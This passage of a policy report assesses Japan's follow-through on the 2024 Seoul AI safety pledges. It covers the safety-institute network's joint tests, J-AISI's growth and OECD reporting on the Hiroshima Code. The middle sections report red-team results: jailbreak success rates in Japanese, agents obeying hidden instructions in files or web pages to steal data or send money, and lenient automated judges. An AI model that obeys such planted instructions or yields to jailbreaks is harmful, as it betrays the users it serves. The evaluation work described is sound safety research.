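Computer Weekly reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had raised a more specific problem a few days earlier. Britain's safety institute could test a company's models only if the company agreed. Governments that depend on such permission may have little to share, however well they cooperate. Bengio had a similar reservation about the companies' Commitments. He told Tech Monitor that they were an important step, but that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

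The loose text was arguably necessary for agreement, because the EU and Japan regulate AI so differently that one or the other might not have endorsed a declaration with legal duties. At Bletchley, governments had also stopped short of identifying risks in detail, partly because, as Nam put it, each nation had "different perspectives". A loose text can also lead to further work. Allen and Adamson credited the hosts with securing the Statement of Intent and saw Seoul as the moment when safety institutes became a serious international effort.

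That reply explains the lack of legal force better than it explains the lack of content. The ministers' Statement had many more parties, yet it was more specific about dangers and timing. If such a varied group could agree on those details, the eleven parties to the Declaration could probably have agreed on a date for their network or a first joint test.

### Promises to check

Some of what Japan endorsed is still definite enough to compare with what it did afterwards:

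- Japan said it would support putting the Code into operation. It should be able to point to something that helped developers apply the Code or helped outsiders see whether they had.
- It backed the creation and expansion of safety institutes, so J-AISI should have gained staff, money or responsibilities.
- Japanese policy should draw on shared scientific assessments such as the International AI Safety Report.
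- J-AISI and at least one foreign partner should have exchanged or built evaluations, with methods that let each use the other's results.
- Japan should have contributed to international standards for AI safety and reported on its progress.
- An international network should exist, with Japan taking part in its work.

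## What Japan did about the pledges, May 2024 to December 2026

### A network within six months

The leaders at Seoul had hoped for an international network, which took six months to set up. On 21 November 2024, J-AISI and its counterparts from eight other countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent.

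CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, calls the Statement the Network's founding document, although the Statement's endorsers and the Network's members differ slightly. Germany and Italy endorsed the Statement but did not join the Network in their own right, while Kenya joined without having endorsed the Statement. The United States was the Network's first chair. The US Department of Commerce hoped the Network would help avoid a "patchwork of global governance" that could hamper innovation, an argument close to Japan's case for interoperability.

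### Testing safeguards in ten languages

J-AISI made its clearest contribution in the Network's second joint test, which the institutes carried out in the months before February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes wanted to know whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Korean or Telugu.

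*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They used about 700 prompts on five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They prepared the prompts in English and nine other languages, though some languages got only part of the set. A third model judged the answers, then people marked them too, and the human verdict counted wherever the two disagreed.

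Anyone can download the two models, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission to test them. This avoided the problem the Ada Lovelace Institute had raised before the Seoul summit, but the tests did not cover the closed models that the leading companies sell.

One of the three prompt collections, AnswerCarefully, came from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, a J-AISI partner. J-AISI provided translations of it and Japanese versions of the other two collections. It ran the Japanese prompts on its own machines and marked the Japanese answers from Singapore's run.

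On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, but the gap was much wider for jailbreaking in Japanese. J-AISI found that 63.7% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. On AnswerCarefully, the first model did slightly better in Japanese than in English, but the test had fewer than 50 questions and the difference was a single answer.

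The judge model also disagreed with the human markers more often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases, than in any of the other nine languages. In one case, the model being tested was asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. It explained what such a test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge model accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail would help someone go ahead with the test.

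In one batch of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable. The judge missed 40 of those, about half, but raised no false alarms, and J-AISI concluded that it showed promise as a screening tool. That conclusion seems generous, because a screening tool is meant to catch such answers.

The test had other weaknesses. The results came from a single run in each language, and most languages had few markers. J-AISI noted that the markers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which might have swayed them. Markers in different countries also applied different standards. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, only the English marker thought the answer was too vague to help a wrongdoer.

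Even so, this is almost exactly the kind of exchange of evaluations described in the Statement of Intent. Singapore and Japan ran the same Japanese prompts on the same models, with only slight differences in the computing set-up. The French example shows why a country can't rely on another's score just because they share a test.

### Testing AI agents

The third test, from July 2025, dealt with AI agents, systems that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. Accounts of Japan's role differ. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits Singapore with leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. This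 more detailed account suggests that Japan contributed substantially but did not lead. J-AISI translated tasks and tools, marked the Japanese results, and joined Australia and South Korea in checking Singapore's marks for the English results.

The fraud and leaks strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The institutes gave two agents simulated tools, such as email or a file reader, and watched how the agents used them. One agent ran on a larger closed model and the other on a smaller open one, but the institutes did not name either model. In some tasks the user was openly malicious. In others the user wanted something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. The remaining tasks were harmless but unclear or risky, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

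An agent passed if it refused a malicious user, did not carry out a hidden instruction, or completed a harmless task safely. J-AISI's staff marked the results as follows.

| Type of task | First model, English | First model, Japanese | Second model, English | Second model, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 49% | 44% | 33% | 27% |
| Harmless request, hidden malicious instruction | 66% | 58% | 8% | 13% |
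| Harmless but unclear or risky request | 68% | 72% | 28% | 35% |

Both models were somewhat worse at refusing malicious users in Japanese. The differences in the bottom row mean very little because that row covers only 25 tasks, and the first model's four-point advantage in Japanese is a difference of one task.

Across all the languages, the larger model passed about 46% of tasks and the smaller one about 23%. Those rates are far below those in the second test, though the institutes had changed the models and the tasks. The failures include both dangerous behavior and incompetence, since an agent that bungled a harmless task failed it. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks.

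Incompetence can also make a model look safer than it is. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but could not finish it, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The same could be true of any language a model handles poorly, so a good safety score in such a language is weak evidence that the next model will be safe.

J-AISI again found the automatic judge unreliable in Japanese. On tasks with hidden instructions, one judge passed the first model 28.9% of the time, about half as often as people did. The same judge was too lenient on tasks with malicious users. The institutes had applied at least one lesson from the second test by keeping the judge's verdicts off the main marking sheet, which went some way towards the blind marking J-AISI had suggested.

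Japan does not appear among the participants in the cybersecurity strand. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking exercises, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. They found that raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small chunks in which models read and write) produced almost no extra successes.

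### A new name for the Network

Members met again in San Diego at the end of 2025 and dropped "safety institutes" from the Network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British government announced the change in December 2025, but Murakami (2026), in *AISIの活動紹介*, slides introducing J-AISI's work, dates it to February 2026. The December date is probably more accurate for the decision, since the announcement came within days of the meeting.

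Japan kept "safety" in its institute's name, although Britain had already renamed its own the AI Security Institute and the United States had also dropped the word.

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers choosing suitable tests, eliciting a model's actual capabilities, and keeping settings and scoring rules comparable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kishida's "interoperable safety evaluation methodologies" would need comparable settings and scoring. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote an accompanying article on an open question in testing. J-AISI did not, although Japan remains a member of the Network.

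### J-AISI's guides and staff

At home, J-AISI has spent much of its time writing guidance. Between May and August 2024 it did a second crosswalk with the United States, this time comparing how the two countries' documents use their main terms in context, and found only small differences of emphasis. It then published guides to evaluating AI safety, red-teaming and managing data quality. Later guides for companies cover appointing a chief AI officer and responding when an AI system causes harm.

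In September 2025 J-AISI released the first version of an open-source tool for testing AI systems against its evaluation guide. The institute planned to reuse existing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, for routine scoring and to focus its own work on the parts specific to its guides. This is a sensible way for a small institute to stay compatible with its partners.

J-AISI's small size became a political concern. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to strengthen it drastically and to aim for 200 staff, on a par with Britain. According to Murakami's slides, J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026 and planned to expand to about 60, less than a third of Takaichi's target.

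J-AISI's work is also changing. Murakami now wants it to be able to run its own evaluations of AI, as the British institute does, and to create Japanese benchmarks with companies and researchers. In her slides, she cites Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and notes that Britain had already tested a range of models. Two years after endorsing cooperation on testing in 2024, Japan was still building much of its own testing capacity.

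### Reporting on the Code of Conduct

Japan's other main promise at Seoul was to support putting the Hiroshima Code into operation. This happened mainly through the OECD's Reporting Framework, which opened in February 2025. Organisations answer its questions online, describing how their practices compare with the Code. The questions include how an organisation identifies risks, who is responsible for them, and how it labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages organisations to update them every year, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

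The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists nineteen organisations that had reported by April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Japan evidently had more success getting its companies to take part in the Hiroshima Process than in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though describing existing practices is also much easier than promising not to release a model.

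The first round eventually produced 25 reports. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the answers of 20 organisations for the OECD and called the Framework the first international voluntary tool of its kind. Outsiders could use the Framework to look up, in one place, what each developer says it does about each part of the Code.

The Framework's reliance on what developers say is also its main limitation. Reporting is voluntary and organisations describe their own practices, so a company with poor practices can decline to report or word its answers carefully. The reports are also hard to compare because the organisations differ so much. A preparatory school, a telephone company and Google all answered in the first round, and an answer that would be good for one might be inadequate for another.

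The OECD addressed part of this in version 2.0, launched in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new questionnaire is simpler and more structured, and takes account of AI agents. It separates companies that build models from those that build applications and those that only use them, so each can focus on the relevant questions. These changes should make reports from similar organisations easier to compare, but the organisations still supply the answers themselves.

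More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and six of the seven Japanese companies from the first round (all except NTT). Many of the others are smaller firms or businesses that mainly use AI, which fits the OECD's aim of wider participation. However, the code is aimed at developers of advanced systems, so the participation of a few key companies matters more than the total number.

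Anthropic and Google are not on the list of pledges, but this does not show that they have withdrawn. Both reported in the first round, and the OECD accepts reports at any time. It asked for submissions by 1 September 2026 only so that it could include them in its next review.

### The Friends Group after its launch

The Friends Group held its first face-to-face meeting in March 2025. Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister, said it had members from "over 50 countries and a region", slightly more than the 49 countries and regions at its launch ten months earlier (Ishiba (2025), in *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA for the Hiroshima AI Process Friends*). Takaichi announced another meeting, to be held in Tokyo in March 2026.

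In his message, Ishiba presented the Reporting Framework to the group and promised that Japan would help improve conditions for developing and using AI, including in developing countries. He also said the government would submit an AI bill to the Diet. The bill became law that June. Murakami, summarising the law, emphasises that it promotes research and use of AI, with the government issuing guidelines in line with international norms and advising companies. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, so Japan had moved slightly beyond purely voluntary guidance.

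### Hiroshima first, and a wider view of the risks

Japanese officials still explain their work on AI safety mainly through the Hiroshima Process. In a presentation dated 1 July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) states that the government established it "following the Hiroshima AI Process". The presentation's timeline includes the launch of the Friends Group in May 2024 but omits the Bletchley summit and the Seoul summit, which took place that same month.

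J-AISI was three months old when the Seoul summit took place, so it could hardly have traced its origin there. But the timeline continues into 2025 and still omits Seoul, so the omission also reflects emphasis. A later slide credits the Network's launch to an American initiative and again leaves out Seoul, even though the Network's mission statement names the Seoul text as its basis. Brief presentations like this one leave out a great deal, but a Japanese official who learned the history from these slides would not know that Seoul had played any part in it.

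The dangers that Japanese leaders talk about have changed more. At Seoul, Kishida named only disinformation. On 9 November 2026, Takaichi joined online a French-hosted meeting on AI security and warned of cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). These dangers are much closer to the concerns governments set out at Bletchley and in the Seoul ministers' statement. She said the effects crossed borders and made international cooperation essential, and that governments should discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks.

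Takaichi also said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Japan had led the Hiroshima Process but had not yet hosted a summit. As host, it would have a large say in the agenda and could ask the other governments to connect the Network's tests to the Code.
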